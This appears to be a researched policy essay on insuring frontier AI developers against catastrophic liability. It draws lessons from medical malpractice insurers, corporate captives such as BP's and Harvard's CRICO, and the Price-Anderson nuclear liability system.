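When commercial insurers left the malpractice market in the 1970s, doctors founded their own insurers, often through state medical societies. Commercial insurers mocked them as "bedpan mutuals", according to Rough Notes, an insurance trade magazine. By 2003 such companies insured about 60% of American doctors in private practice.

The new insurers paid few claims in their first years because they had no earlier patients to cover. Members could pay about what a commercial insurer would have charged, and the company could keep much of the money as capital. Most of the new companies also sold claims-made policies, which made costs easier to predict but left doctors with a gap in coverage when they changed insurers. For example, a surgeon who switches in 2002 needs extra cover for a patient who was hurt in 2000 and sues in 2003, after the old policy has ended.

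Doctor-owned insurers also know the local hospitals, doctors and courts better than commercial companies do. Several told GAO that they put more effort into preventing injuries than commercial companies did. The insurer owned by Harvard's hospitals, for example, promoted stricter standards for anaesthesia. Doctor-owned insurers have little reason to overcharge, because they usually return any surplus to members as dividends.

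Despite these advantages, doctor-owned insurers still went through the cycle. As a group, they went from a profit of 23% of premiums in 1995 to a loss of 13% in 2002. Some failed. MIIX, founded by New Jersey doctors, stopped selling insurance after heavy losses, and state regulators later took it over. Two insurers founded by hospitals also collapsed, PHICO in Pennsylvania and Reciprocal of America in Virginia. Fraud also played a part at Reciprocal, where two senior executives pleaded guilty. When a licensed insurer becomes insolvent, a state guaranty fund normally pays its claims, but only up to a limit, so some patients and doctors still lose money.

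An insurer that covers one profession in one state faces a risk that it cannot remove by adding customers there. Surgeons make mistakes independently, but the same judges, jurors and legislators affect all of them. If the state's highest court strikes down a limit on damages and the average payment rises by 20%, the insurer's claims cost 20% more on average, whether it covers 1,000 doctors or 10,000. An insurer can spread this risk by selling in other states, but several that tried had to price doctors and courts they knew less well. In 2003 two companies with roots in the medical profession, SCPIE in California and First Professionals in Florida, were retreating to their home states.

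Reinsurance lets an insurer spread its risk without having to understand other states' markets. After 1998, the price of reinsurance rose by 50% to 100% for some malpractice insurers, partly because reinsurers had suffered heavy losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001. One insurer estimated that a 50% rise added only 2% to 3% to its doctors' premiums. Some other insurers avoided the higher price by covering more of each loss themselves, which increased their risk while their capital was shrinking.

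### Pools and funds set up by states

Many states passed laws creating joint underwriting associations, pools in which the state's insurers take part to cover doctors whom ordinary insurers refused. Because a pool like this attracts those doctors, it has to charge high premiums or make somebody cover its deficits.

Pennsylvania's association instead built up so much surplus that in 2017 the legislature ordered it to hand over $200 million. The association and the state's medical society, PAMED, fought the transfer for years, but the state took $100 million in its 2025–26 budget to help cover a deficit, according to PAMED's *JUA Fund Transfer Finalized in 2025–2026 Pennsylvania Budget*.

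Patient compensation funds, by contrast, cover the upper part of large claims for every doctor, including those who can easily buy insurance. In Pennsylvania, doctors normally have to get $500,000 of cover per claim from an insurer or an approved self-insurance plan, and a state fund called Mcare pays up to $500,000 more. Every doctor who does at least half of their work in the state must contribute. The fund can adjust a contribution by up to 20% for the doctor's claims record, according to the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *About Mcare*, so the contribution depends only slightly on how safe the doctor is.

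Mcare and its predecessor charged doctors each year for the claims that came due that year and never set aside money for future claims. This is cheap at first, because few claims have come due, but the debt to patients already injured keeps growing. By 2001 the unfunded debt was about $2.1 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2001). That is about eleven times what Mcare expected to pay out in 2022–23.

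A 2001 bill would have phased the fund out within six years, but Mcare still exists. Closing it would make today's doctors pay for full private cover against their own mistakes and also for injuries that other doctors, some now retired, caused years ago. According to the Pennsylvania House Appropriations Committee's *Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error Fund*, paying the old claims would take several decades, and doctors' groups have refused to support closing the fund unless taxpayers cover those claims.

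The fund also had trouble building a reserve. It had kept unspent money from good years, and doctors and hospitals sued to have that money counted towards their next payments. A state court agreed with them in 2013. The judge wrote that "stability is not a value expressed in the MCare act", and that the fund could borrow if it ran out (Insurance Journal, 2013). Pennsylvania therefore had one insurance scheme with too little money and another whose savings the legislature took to balance its budget. Legislators would be similarly tempted to take the savings of a state fund for AI accidents, which might collect money for decades before it paid a large claim.

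States could also act quickly when they were willing to insure doctors themselves. In 2002 a major hospital in West Virginia lost its top trauma rating for about a month because too few orthopaedic surgeons would take emergency calls. It regained the rating after the state extended its own liability insurance to doctors who did a lot of trauma work.

### Practising with little or no cover

Large hospitals increasingly paid claims themselves. By 2003 about 40% of the American Hospital Association's members were self-insured, and most bought insurance only for claims above a threshold. At some Nevada hospitals that threshold rose from $1 million to $2 million, so each large claim could cost them $1 million more. Anderson says that half of Texas nursing homes had no insurance in the four years before 2003.

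Some individual doctors also went without insurance, which Florida allows under conditions that include telling patients. An uninsured doctor risks personal savings with every claim. An injured patient may also find it hard to collect, because Florida and Texas protect most people's homes from creditors and state guaranty funds do not pay for doctors who insure themselves.

Insured doctors seldom paid anything personally. *Malpractice payouts and malpractice insurance* (Silver, Zeiler and colleagues) examined Texas claims that ended in payments of at least $25,000 between 1990 and 2003. Most of the doctors had less than $1 million of cover. Settlements at the policy limit were common, and payments above it were rare. If a doctor with a $500,000 policy made a mistake that left a newborn needing $5 million of lifetime care, the family would usually have had to accept about $500,000, unless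 it could also sue the hospital.

The policy limit therefore worked as an informal cap on what patients could recover, and doctors could lower that cap by buying less insurance. Adjusted for inflation, their policies did shrink over the period. Large AI developers cannot expect the same treatment. Lawyers settle for the policy limit because going after a doctor's house and pension is rarely worth the trouble, but Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would be well worth pursuing. A small developer with few assets is in a position more like the doctor's.

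### Caps on damages

Doctors' most popular remedy was to persuade legislators to cap jury awards. About 30 states now have caps, and nine adopted them after the crisis of the early 2000s. Most cap only noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering, so patients can still recover medical bills and lost wages in full.

Caps on pain and suffering awards reduce the number of lawsuits as well as the size of awards, because patients' lawyers usually get a share of the award and nothing if they lose. Suppose a retired patient has $50,000 in medical bills and might win $600,000 for pain and suffering. A lawyer who takes a third would earn about $217,000. With a $250,000 cap, the lawyer would earn at most $100,000, which may not justify years of work and the cost of expert witnesses when there is a good chance of losing. Retired people and children, who have no wages to lose, are therefore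 the most likely to go without a lawyer.

After Texas capped noneconomic damages in 2003, the number of paid claims fell by 60%, the average payment by 42%, and total payouts per person by about 75%, according to Hyman. Sharkey (2005), however, found that such caps had no statistically significant effect on total compensation in jury verdicts from 22 states in 1992, 1996 and 2001. Sharkey suggests that lawyers made up for the caps by seeking more for economic losses such as future care. Both findings can be true because verdicts come only from cases that lawyers still thought worth taking to trial.

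The effect of caps on premiums is less clear. GAO's *Medical Malpractice* (2003) reports that average premiums for three specialties rose between 2001 and 2002 by about 10% in states with a $250,000 cap and by about 29% in states with limited reforms. GAO could not determine how much of the difference the caps caused. Supporters of caps often cite California, which capped pain and suffering awards in 1975, but its voters also approved a law in 1988 that cut insurance rates by 20% and let consumers challenge large increases.

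Anderson credits the Texas cap with cutting doctors' premiums by more than half, but premiums fell across the country after 2005 and had returned to mid-1990s levels by 2021. Caps probably still made insurance cheaper, since an insurer that pays out 75% less can charge less. But caps do little about the delay and the price competition that turned moderate changes in cost into sudden shortages.

### Did patients lose access to care?

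Doctors' groups warned that high premiums were driving doctors out of whole states. GAO checked these reports in five states with acknowledged problems and found harm in scattered places, many of them rural. After a hospital in central Mississippi closed its maternity unit, women had to travel about 65 miles to give birth. The northern tip of West Virginia had no full-time neurosurgeon for about two years, and hospitals had to send patients 60 miles or more.

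Some of the most dramatic closures were partly protests. In July 2002, more than 60 orthopaedic surgeons in Las Vegas ended their contracts with Nevada's only top-level trauma centre to draw attention to premiums, and the centre closed for 11 days. In Jacksonville, Florida, at least 19 general surgeons took leave after the legislature failed to pass a cap on damages. Patients were still in danger, but these cases do not show that insurance was unavailable to the surgeons at any price.

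GAO contacted 49 hospitals, mostly in places where it had reason to expect trouble, and 26 confirmed that they had fewer surgeons on call. Fourteen of the 26 had kept their full range of emergency services or had got their surgeons back. Some reports of doctors leaving were wrong or involved very few doctors, and records from Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people, showed no widespread fall in the operations that doctors said they were avoiding. The American Medical Association objected that the study was too narrow to support this conclusion.

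Later research on Texas agrees with GAO. *Does Tort Reform Affect Physician Supply?* (Hyman, Silver and colleagues, 2012) found that the supply of doctors was not measurably lower before the 2003 reform and did not measurably improve after it, including among rural doctors and in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Most doctors apparently paid the higher premiums, which is easier for a surgeon with a full waiting list than for a company with cheaper competitors. But state averages can hide the loss of a single neurosurgeon, which matters a great deal to people nearby.

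### Did doctors become less careful?

Military hospitals show how doctors behave when some of their patients cannot sue. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but they can sue over care at a civilian one. Their family members can sue in either case. When the government closed hospitals on some bases, many patients moved to civilian care, where active-duty patients gained the right to sue that their relatives already had. Using this difference, *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) estimates that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The paper describes this evidence as suggestive. The result implies that some of the care doctors provide for fear of lawsuits does patients little good.

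*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps on malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, with hospitals in other states. Preventable harm, measured by standard indicators that cover events such as infections and surgical accidents, became more common after the caps. Deaths did not increase, according to Relias Media, a publisher for health care managers.

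Other studies fall between the two. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) estimated that the liability system does little to raise the quality of care. In a study focused on heart patients, Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black found no evidence that damage caps affected mortality.

The disagreement is partly about what the researchers measured. Many things affect whether a heart patient dies, so a small decline in care may not show up in death rates. Infections after surgery are more directly the hospital's doing, but hospital records of them are imperfect. If hospitals in the capped states became better at recording infections for some unrelated reason, safety would appear to have fallen.

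The studies also capture different kinds of precaution. A doctor can order an extra scan only for patients who might sue, but a hospital cannot easily have one standard of hand-washing for soldiers and another for their families. Frakes and Gruber compared patients within one health system, so they would mostly miss precautions that all its patients share. A statewide cap reduces a hospital's liability for nearly everyone at once, and may lead it to spend less on such precautions. If so, fear of lawsuits both causes wasteful tests and keeps hospitals safer, and each study found one of these effects.

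An AI developer's safety work is more like hand-washing than like an extra scan, because everyone who uses a model depends on the same training and testing. Zabinski and Black's result is therefore probably the better guide to what would happen if legislators capped developers' liability. The light aircraft study, in which accidents fell after manufacturers' liability ended, seems less relevant. Pilots responded by flying more carefully, but patients under anaesthetic and strangers harmed by someone else's AI system can't take similar precautions.

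### How far doctors resemble AI developers

Malpractice claims are fairly easy to pool. At the Texas rate of 4.6 paid claims per 100 doctors, an insurer with 1,000 doctors can expect 46 payments a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is between six and seven payments, or about 14% of the average. Few claims are large enough to threaten an insurer. The average large payment in Texas was $528,000 in 2002, and half were $200,000 or less.

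Texas insurers paid patients a total of about $515 million that year. The hypothetical developer's $50 billion accident would equal about 97 years of such payments in a single loss. Insurers also had decades of records of doctors' mistakes, even if they did not always use them well, while nobody has any record of a $50 billion AI accident. Malpractice was therefore much easier to insure than a frontier developer's risk, and insurers still dropped many doctors three times in 30 years.

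Being numerous also helped doctors replace the insurers that left. Thousands of doctors in one state could each contribute a modest sum and found a company that no single member's mistake could ruin. Frontier AI developers are less like doctors in this respect, because there are only a handful of them and they compete fiercely. Deployers are a closer match, since there are many of them and most of their claims will be small. A clinic whose chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose has much the same problem as a doctor who makes that mistake. But a doctor's error usually harms one patient, while the same faulty model may be answering questions at hundreds of other clinics.

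## What changes when a developer insures itself through a captive?

Frontier developers are too few to easily form a shared insurer as doctors have, but each can set up a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. The captive gives the developer an insurance licence and access to reinsurance. However, the developer supplies the captive's starting capital, so a captive alone does little to change how careful the developer is.

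### How a captive works

The parent company first chooses where to license the captive from among 70 jurisdictions, 39 of them US states, according to the Vermont Legislature's *2026 Vermont Captives Fact Sheet* (2026). The regulator reviews a business plan and an estimate of likely losses, and requires the parent to put in capital. Vermont's legal minimum for a pure captive is only $250,000, although the state can demand more if the captive takes on large risks.

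The captive sells its parent a policy with a retention, a limit and exclusions, as any insurer would. It invests the parent's premiums and keeps reserves for claims. When the parent owes damages, the captive pays up to the limit. If claims are lower than expected, the captive can return the surplus to the parent as a dividend, usually with the regulator's approval.

A captive can save money on losses that arise regularly, because the parent keeps the profit that an outside insurer would have made. The rating agency AM Best estimates that the roughly 150 US captives it rates saved more than $8 billion over five years, according to Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*. That averages about $11 million a year per captive. More than 6,000 captives operate worldwide and collect about $240 billion a year in premiums.

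A captive's premiums build up too slowly to cover rare, enormous losses, so the developer has to provide most of the money for such losses at the start. Otherwise the captive can pay claims only up to the amount it holds.

The main advantage of a captive over keeping the same money in the company's own bank account is access to reinsurance, because reinsurers normally sell only to insurers. In 2020 the captive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, obtained earthquake cover through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if the disaster happens. A captive can also help when customers or laws require proof of insurance. If they insist on an ordinary licensed insurer, that insurer can issue the policy for a fee and pass the risk to the captive, which is called fronting. Trout adds that captives file less paperwork with regulators and have to share less information than other insurers.

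The tax advantage is less certain. A US company can usually deduct insurance premiums when it pays them, but it can deduct money it sets aside for losses only when it pays a claim. Premiums paid to a captive count as insurance only if the captive spreads risk, for example across many subsidiaries. Premiums paid to a captive that covers one AI developer against one kind of accident may not qualify.

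### Captives at technology companies

Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for cyber and social media liabilities, according to Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a digest of a *Financial Times* article. Microsoft licensed its captive, Cypress Insurance Company, in Arizona. In 2018 Microsoft paid nearly $900,000 in taxes, interest and penalties after Washington State's insurance commissioner objected that Cypress had no authority to insure risks there. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, has a captive in Hawaii, listed in the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Recap of Captives* (2026). Companies rarely disclose what their captives cover, so it is unclear whether any of these would pay for harm caused by an AI model.

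OpenAI has at least considered forming a captive. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed the idea, but Reuters, in a summary carried by Insurance Journal, said it could not verify the report. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Head of Insurance and Risk Management* lists leading the evaluation of captive insurance among the duties, so the company had apparently not decided whether to form a captive when it advertised the post.

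AI companies may also set up captives to insure their data centres. Michael Serricchio of the insurance broker Marsh expects "explosive growth" in captives for data centres, many of which are larger than anything insurers have covered before. He told Naik that some liability risk will end up in the same captives. If so, rebuilding a data centre after a tornado could use up money that people injured by the company's models might later need.

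A captive is a more ordinary choice for deployers than for developers. According to The Royal Gazette, KPMG consultant Troy Dort suggested adding AI liability to an existing captive, or to existing policies, instead of paying the extra that insurers charge for a risk they don't yet understand. That makes sense for a bank whose chatbot causes a few small claims a month, because the bank can predict the claims and has other money to cover them if it is wrong. A frontier developer cannot predict its largest risk and may not be able to pay for it.

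### The safety measure again

Suppose the developer with $20 billion in assets moves $5 billion of them into a pure captive. After the $50 billion accident, the captive pays its $5 billion and the parent loses the other $15 billion, so the owners lose $20 billion, as before. They still decline the $150 million safety measure, because halving a 1% chance of that loss saves them only $100 million a year on average.

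The result is the same even if the captive sets its premium perfectly. The measure would cut the parent's annual premium for $5 billion of cover from $50 million to $25 million, but the captive would receive $25 million less, and the same shareholders own both companies.

Reinsurance can change the result because it brings in other people's money. Suppose the captive sells the parent a policy that covers up to $20 billion of losses above the first $15 billion, which the parent pays itself. The captive keeps the first $5 billion of that cover and buys reinsurance for the other $15 billion. If the reinsurers charge only for expected losses, the premium is $150 million a year, or $75 million if the developer adopts the measure. Adopting it now saves the developer $75 million on reinsurance and $100 million on its own expected losses. That $175 million total exceeds the measure's cost, so the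 developer adopts it.

| Where the money is | Victims receive after the accident | Yearly saving from the measure | Adopts it for $150 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion in the parent | $20 billion | $100 million | No |
| $15 billion in the parent, $5 billion in a captive | $20 billion | $100 million | No |
| The same, plus $15 billion of reinsurance at a flat price | $35 billion | $100 million | No |
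| The same, plus $15 billion of risk-priced reinsurance | $35 billion | $175 million | Yes |

The developer is unlikely to buy this reinsurance by choice, as with ordinary insurance above its assets. Its expected costs would be $325 million a year with the reinsurance and the measure, compared with $200 million with neither. Investors' 5% charge for keeping the money available would add $750 million.

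It may not find a seller either. Trout estimates that even the companies with the most commercial cover have no more than $20 billion, spread over several policies, and insurers understand those companies' risks far better than they understand AI. Other captives could not easily cover the risk. Vermont's captives had a combined $88.7 billion in capital and surplus at the end of 2025, according to DRM's *Captive Insurance Update*, so one $50 billion accident would use up more than half of it.

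A captive can make its owner more careful if it takes on losses that other people used to bear. Coalition, which sells cyber insurance backed by larger insurers, founded a captive in 2021 to carry part of that risk itself. Its head of insurance said this would "more closely align our financial incentives with our customers", according to Carrier Management (2021). An AI developer could also use a captive to cover deployers for its models' errors. The developer would then pay for some of the harm that its standard contracts now leave with customers, and would save money by preventing it.

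### When ring-fenced money reaches victims

A captive is a separate company with its own creditors. If the parent goes bankrupt, the parent's lenders and suppliers take over its shares in the captive, but they normally cannot take the captive's money until it has paid the claims on its policies. This separation can help injured people, who would otherwise have to share the money with those lenders and suppliers.

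Suppose the developer also owes $25 billion to suppliers and lenders without collateral. If all $20 billion is in the parent, the parent's debts after the accident total $75 billion, and every creditor gets about 27 cents on the dollar. The victims receive $13.3 billion. If $5 billion is in the captive, the victims collect that first, then share the parent's remaining $15 billion with the other creditors, for a total of about $14.6 billion. The additional $1.3 billion comes from the suppliers and lenders, since the captive adds no money.

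The benefit is larger if the parent spends its money before a court decides the claims, which can take years. A developer with heavy computing commitments could run out of cash in that time. The victims might then get nothing from the parent but could still collect $5 billion from the captive. Ring-fencing also means the owners still have that $5 billion to lose, when they would otherwise have even less reason to be careful as the company declined.

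This protection depends on details that the parent largely controls. Captives often lend money back to their parents, and a loan to a bankrupt company may be worth very little. Some policies only reimburse the parent for damages it has already paid, so a parent that cannot pay may have nothing to claim. State guaranty funds generally do not cover captives. A captive with too little capital can run out of money after one large claim, as Briefly notes. To make ring-fencing reliable, a regulator would have to restrict loans and dividends to the parent and require the policy to pay victims even when the parent is insolvent.

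### BP and the Deepwater Horizon spill

Most large companies pay small losses themselves and insure the large ones, but the oil company BP decided to do roughly the opposite. Doherty and Smith (1993) explain why in *Corporate Insurance Strategy*, their study of BP. For losses below $10 million, BP let its local managers buy insurance, because many insurers competed for that business and handled routine claims efficiently. BP chose to bear most larger losses itself because few insurers covered them, it had paid far more in premiums than it had recovered in claims, and its own engineers understood refineries and oil rigs better than underwriters did. For losses above about $500 million, it could find hardly any cover at any price. BP expected about three losses of that size in a century, averaging about $1 billion each.

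In April 2010, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed 11 workers and started an oil spill that cost BP more than $65 billion. BP's captive, Jupiter Insurance, covered at most $700 million for any one event, or about 1% of the spill's cost. BP also tried to claim on $750 million of liability insurance held by Transocean, the rig's owner, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this insurance did not cover BP's liability for the oil that leaked from the well.

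BP could pay the people harmed by the spill, so they did not have to rely on its captive. The company agreed to put $20 billion into a compensation fund, suspended its dividend and sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of assets. An AI developer might find it harder to raise money by selling assets. BP's other oil fields were worth about as much after the spill as before, but a developer's most valuable assets after a catastrophe might be the same models that caused it, and customers might be afraid to use them.

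BP was worth about $180 billion before the spill, so it was not judgment-proof even against a $65 billion loss. In Shavell's model, that should have given BP a strong reason to be careful. But the presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed management failures at BP and its contractors, which supports Trout's view that a company can have plenty to lose and still take too little care. It is less clear that outside insurers would have prevented the accident, since Transocean had them and the commission criticised it too.

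### CRICO and safer anaesthesia

Captives have a more encouraging record in medicine. In 1976, during a shortage of malpractice cover, the hospitals affiliated with Harvard University founded the Controlled Risk Insurance Company, now CRICO. It is a group captive, which the hospitals own together and which covers them and their doctors. Because it handled all their claims, it could see that anaesthetists were about 3% of the doctors it insured but accounted for about 12% of its payouts.

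A committee of Harvard anaesthetists studied the worst cases and concluded that most were preventable, often because nobody had noticed soon enough that a patient was not breathing properly. In 1985 the hospitals adopted minimum standards that required an anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout the operation, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards in 1986, and CRICO lowered anaesthetists' premiums.

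John Eichhorn, who led the committee, later counted the severe accidents caused solely by anaesthesia among about a million relatively healthy patients at nine Harvard hospitals. There were ten in 757,000 operations before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. The rate fell by about two-thirds, but there were so few accidents that, even if the standards had made no difference, there was about a one-in-five chance that at most one of the 11 would fall in the later period.

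The American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project in the mid-1980s. Anaesthetists read insurers' files on closed malpractice claims from across the country and recorded what had gone wrong. They found that breathing problems accounted for about a third of the claims, that most of these patients had died or suffered brain damage, and that better monitoring would probably have prevented most of the injuries. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to copy the project, which they credit with turning pooled claims data into practices that helped to sharply reduce deaths.

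Anaesthesia did become much safer by some measures. *To Err Is Human* (Institute of Medicine, 1999) put deaths from anaesthesia at about one in 5,000 operations in the early 1980s and one in 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. The share of claims in the project's database that involved death or brain damage also fell, from more than half of those from the 1970s to less than a third of those from the 1990s.

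It's uncertain how much of this improvement came from the standards or from claims data. Anaesthetists were also getting better drugs, equipment and training. Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist who reviewed the evidence in 2002, argued that studies had defined anaesthesia deaths too differently for their rates to be compared, and found a rate of about one in 13,000 in two groups of hospitals in the 1990s. In 2006 the Closed Claims researchers concluded that the decline in claims for death and brain damage seemed unrelated to the spread of the two main monitoring devices. Danish researchers randomly assigned about 20,800 patients to have surgery with or without one of these devices, the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and found no significant difference in complications. But the trial was too small to settle the matter, because at Harvard's earlier accident rate it would probably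 not have included a single severe accident.

Hindsight may also have influenced the people who read the files. In an experiment by the Closed Claims researchers, anaesthetists read descriptions of the same treatment that ended in either a temporary or a permanent injury. They were 31 percentage points less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent.

Harvard's anaesthetists did learn which problems to look for from CRICO's claims data, and that is probably the most useful precedent for AI. But this depended on combining the claims of several hospitals, and a pure captive would have only its parent's claims, which the parent already knows about. It also helped that the hospitals could easily check compliance with the new rules, for example by confirming that an anaesthetist had recorded a patient's blood pressure every five minutes. Nobody yet knows which few checks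 would prevent the worst AI accidents.

### Should a pure captive satisfy an insurance requirement?

Companies often use captives to meet legal requirements, such as the duty to insure employees against injuries at work. Trout argues that lawmakers should not allow this for frontier AI. Under Trout's proposal, the few leading developers would have to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure, from an insurer with a high financial rating, and a pure captive would not qualify.

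Trout's main concern is that a captive has no independent judgement, rather than that the largest developers would be unable to pay. If a developer believes the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% when it is really 1%, its captive will probably charge $2 million a year for $2 billion of cover instead of $20 million. The captive is also unlikely to refuse cover for a model that its parent wants to release before a rival does, or to pay for safety research that would help the whole industry.

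Other controls on captives are fairly weak. An ordinary insurer may lose customers if a rating agency lowers its rating, but a pure captive has only one customer, which may have asked it to take the risk. Regulators still enforce minimum solvency standards, but states compete to attract captives because they bring jobs and tax revenue. Vermont collected about $33 million in captive premium taxes in 2024, and its fact sheet describes the competition as getting "fiercer".

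Trout also worries that if the largest developers insured themselves, there might be too few customers left to support a market, and smaller developers might have no way to meet the requirement.

The running example suggests that an outside insurer would influence the developer mostly by refusing cover. On a $2 billion policy, the safety measure would lower a risk-priced premium by only $10 million a year. Even with the $100 million reduction in the developer's own expected losses, the savings would be less than the measure's $150 million cost. But if the developer needed a policy to operate, and the insurer would sell one only if the developer adopted the measure, the developer would probably comply. A competing insurer might sell cover without the measure, which would save it only $10 million a year in expected claims. This is one reason to prefer a single specialised insurer for the whole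 industry, as Trout does.

Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, argue that liability insurance should not be the only kind of financial security for the risks of new technologies. This is a good argument if the main purpose is to compensate victims, since $2 billion that a captive actually holds is worth as much to them as $2 billion from an outside insurer. It doesn't answer Trout's concern about judgement, because setting money aside doesn't give anyone else the power to overrule the developer.

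A more serious difficulty is that developers may find no insurer willing to cover them. Trout expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and probably to refuse much more than $500 million. If the law barred captives and offered nothing in their place, the leading developers would have to stop work, which Trout calls a "pyrrhic victory". Trout proposes that developers form a mutual, with the government threatening to make insurers set up a joint underwriting association if they don't. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual. Until one exists, a captive may be the only insurer a developer can find.

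People in the captive industry see captives as a way to bring in outside insurers later. *Captive Insurers Step Up to Cover Emerging Risks* (Wright, 2025) describes them as a solution for risks that insurers have declined, including AI. Speakers at a forum for risk managers suggested using captives to try out new kinds of cover and collect the data that reinsurers need, with a review after 12 to 24 months (Captive International, *AIRMIC Captive Forum*). That could work for common errors if the captive shares its data, but insurers would learn almost nothing about catastrophes. A developer with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe has a 98% chance of getting through two years without one, and a developer with a 0.1% risk has a 99.8% chance, so an insurer could not tell them apart after two years without a catastrophe.

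The reinsurance example suggests a compromise in which a captive could satisfy the requirement if independent reinsurers carried a large share of the risk and set their own price for it. Lawmakers would probably need a rule like this even if they barred pure captives, because a highly rated insurer could issue a $2 billion policy for a fee and pass the whole risk back to the developer's captive, an arrangement called fronting. To prevent this, the law would have to specify how much of the loss must fall on someone other than the developer.

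## How did nuclear power get cover that insurers would not sell?

American power companies wanted to build nuclear reactors in the 1950s, but insurers would cover only a small part of the harm an accident might do. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance and limits what they can owe for an accident. After an accident in 1979, the owners set up a safety institute and a mutual insurer.

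### Why insurers held back

Until 1954, US law did not let private companies own reactors. When Congress changed the law, insurers had no accident records to calculate premiums from and, according to National Geographic, were unwilling to take on the uncertainty of the new technology. A 1957 government study estimated that a severe accident near a large city could kill 3,400 people and cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Insurers could offer $60 million of liability cover for a reactor by combining their capital, less than 1% of that maximum.

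Congress wanted money to be available for the public after an accident, and it wanted to remove the fear of huge claims that kept private companies out of the industry, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The government therefore promised to pay up to $500 million on top of the insurers' $60 million, and Congress capped the industry's liability at the total of $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage in the government's own worst-case estimate.

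In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's promise to pay with charges on reactor owners, and it finished doing so for large reactors by 1982. Congress raised the liability cap to about $7 billion in 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the cap at about $16.3 billion per accident now. Congress has extended the system to 2065.

### Who would pay today

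If a US reactor caused the same $50 billion of harm as the hypothetical AI developer's accident, the money would come from these sources.

| Who pays | Most they would pay | Part of the $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A pool of private insurers | $500 million per site | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 covered reactors, after the accident | $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
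| Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount | $33.7 billion |

The member companies of the pool, American Nuclear Insurers, share the risk of each policy, so if 20 of them took equal shares of a $500 million policy, each would lose at most $25 million. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year, or 0.22% of the limit. Trout expects insurers to charge AI developers 6% to 10% of the limit. The average premium for all nuclear sites is $1.5 million, so the pool collects roughly $80 million a year from a little over 50 sites, and one full payout would use up about six years of premiums.

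The owners would pay their $15 billion only after an accident. Each owner promises to pay an equal share, per reactor, of any damage above $500 million, wherever in the country the accident happens. An owner never has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in one year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Victims of a severe accident would therefore depend on the owners staying solvent for years. Congress has promised to consider further compensation above the cap, but the Act does not say where the money would come from.

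This arrangement weakens the link between a plant's safety and what its owner pays. If an accident costs $10 billion, the pool pays $500 million and each of the 95 reactors owes $100 million. The owner of the damaged plant pays the same charge per reactor as every other owner. *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that owners therefore have no incentive to consider the cost of hazards specific to their plants. That is largely true of harm to neighbours, but an owner also loses a valuable plant, and the shared charge gives the other owners a reason to monitor that owner's safety.

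The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if a similar accident struck three reactors at one US site, liability would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the owners' charge would apply separately to each reactor. Japan does not cap its operators' liability, but its government still had to provide money because the plant's operator could not pay. Abolishing the American cap would therefore not guarantee full compensation.

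### Liability channelled to the operator

Reactor owners must accept all liability for nuclear harm to the public, even if someone else made the mistake. If a supplier's faulty valve starts an accident, the owner's cover pays the victims. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

Channelling liability to one company helps insurers offer more cover. Suppose a reactor owner and nine suppliers each had to buy a $500 million policy. One accident could lead to claims on all ten, so insurers would risk $5 billion on a single plant. If one policy covered everyone, they would risk $500 million. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives this as one reason to channel AI liability in the same way. But suppliers then don't pay the victims of their own mistakes, so the owner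 has to police them through contracts and inspections.

Insurers exclude nuclear accidents from all other US property and liability policies because Price-Anderson covers those claims. A family living near a plant would therefore claim under Price-Anderson, not on its home insurance. The new generative AI exclusions, by contrast, remove cover that nothing else replaces.

### What it paid after Three Mile Island

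In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children who lived nearby to leave. The insurers already had money ready, and their staff advanced living expenses to the families. The staff asked them to return anything they did not spend, and people sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action by local residents over economic losses.

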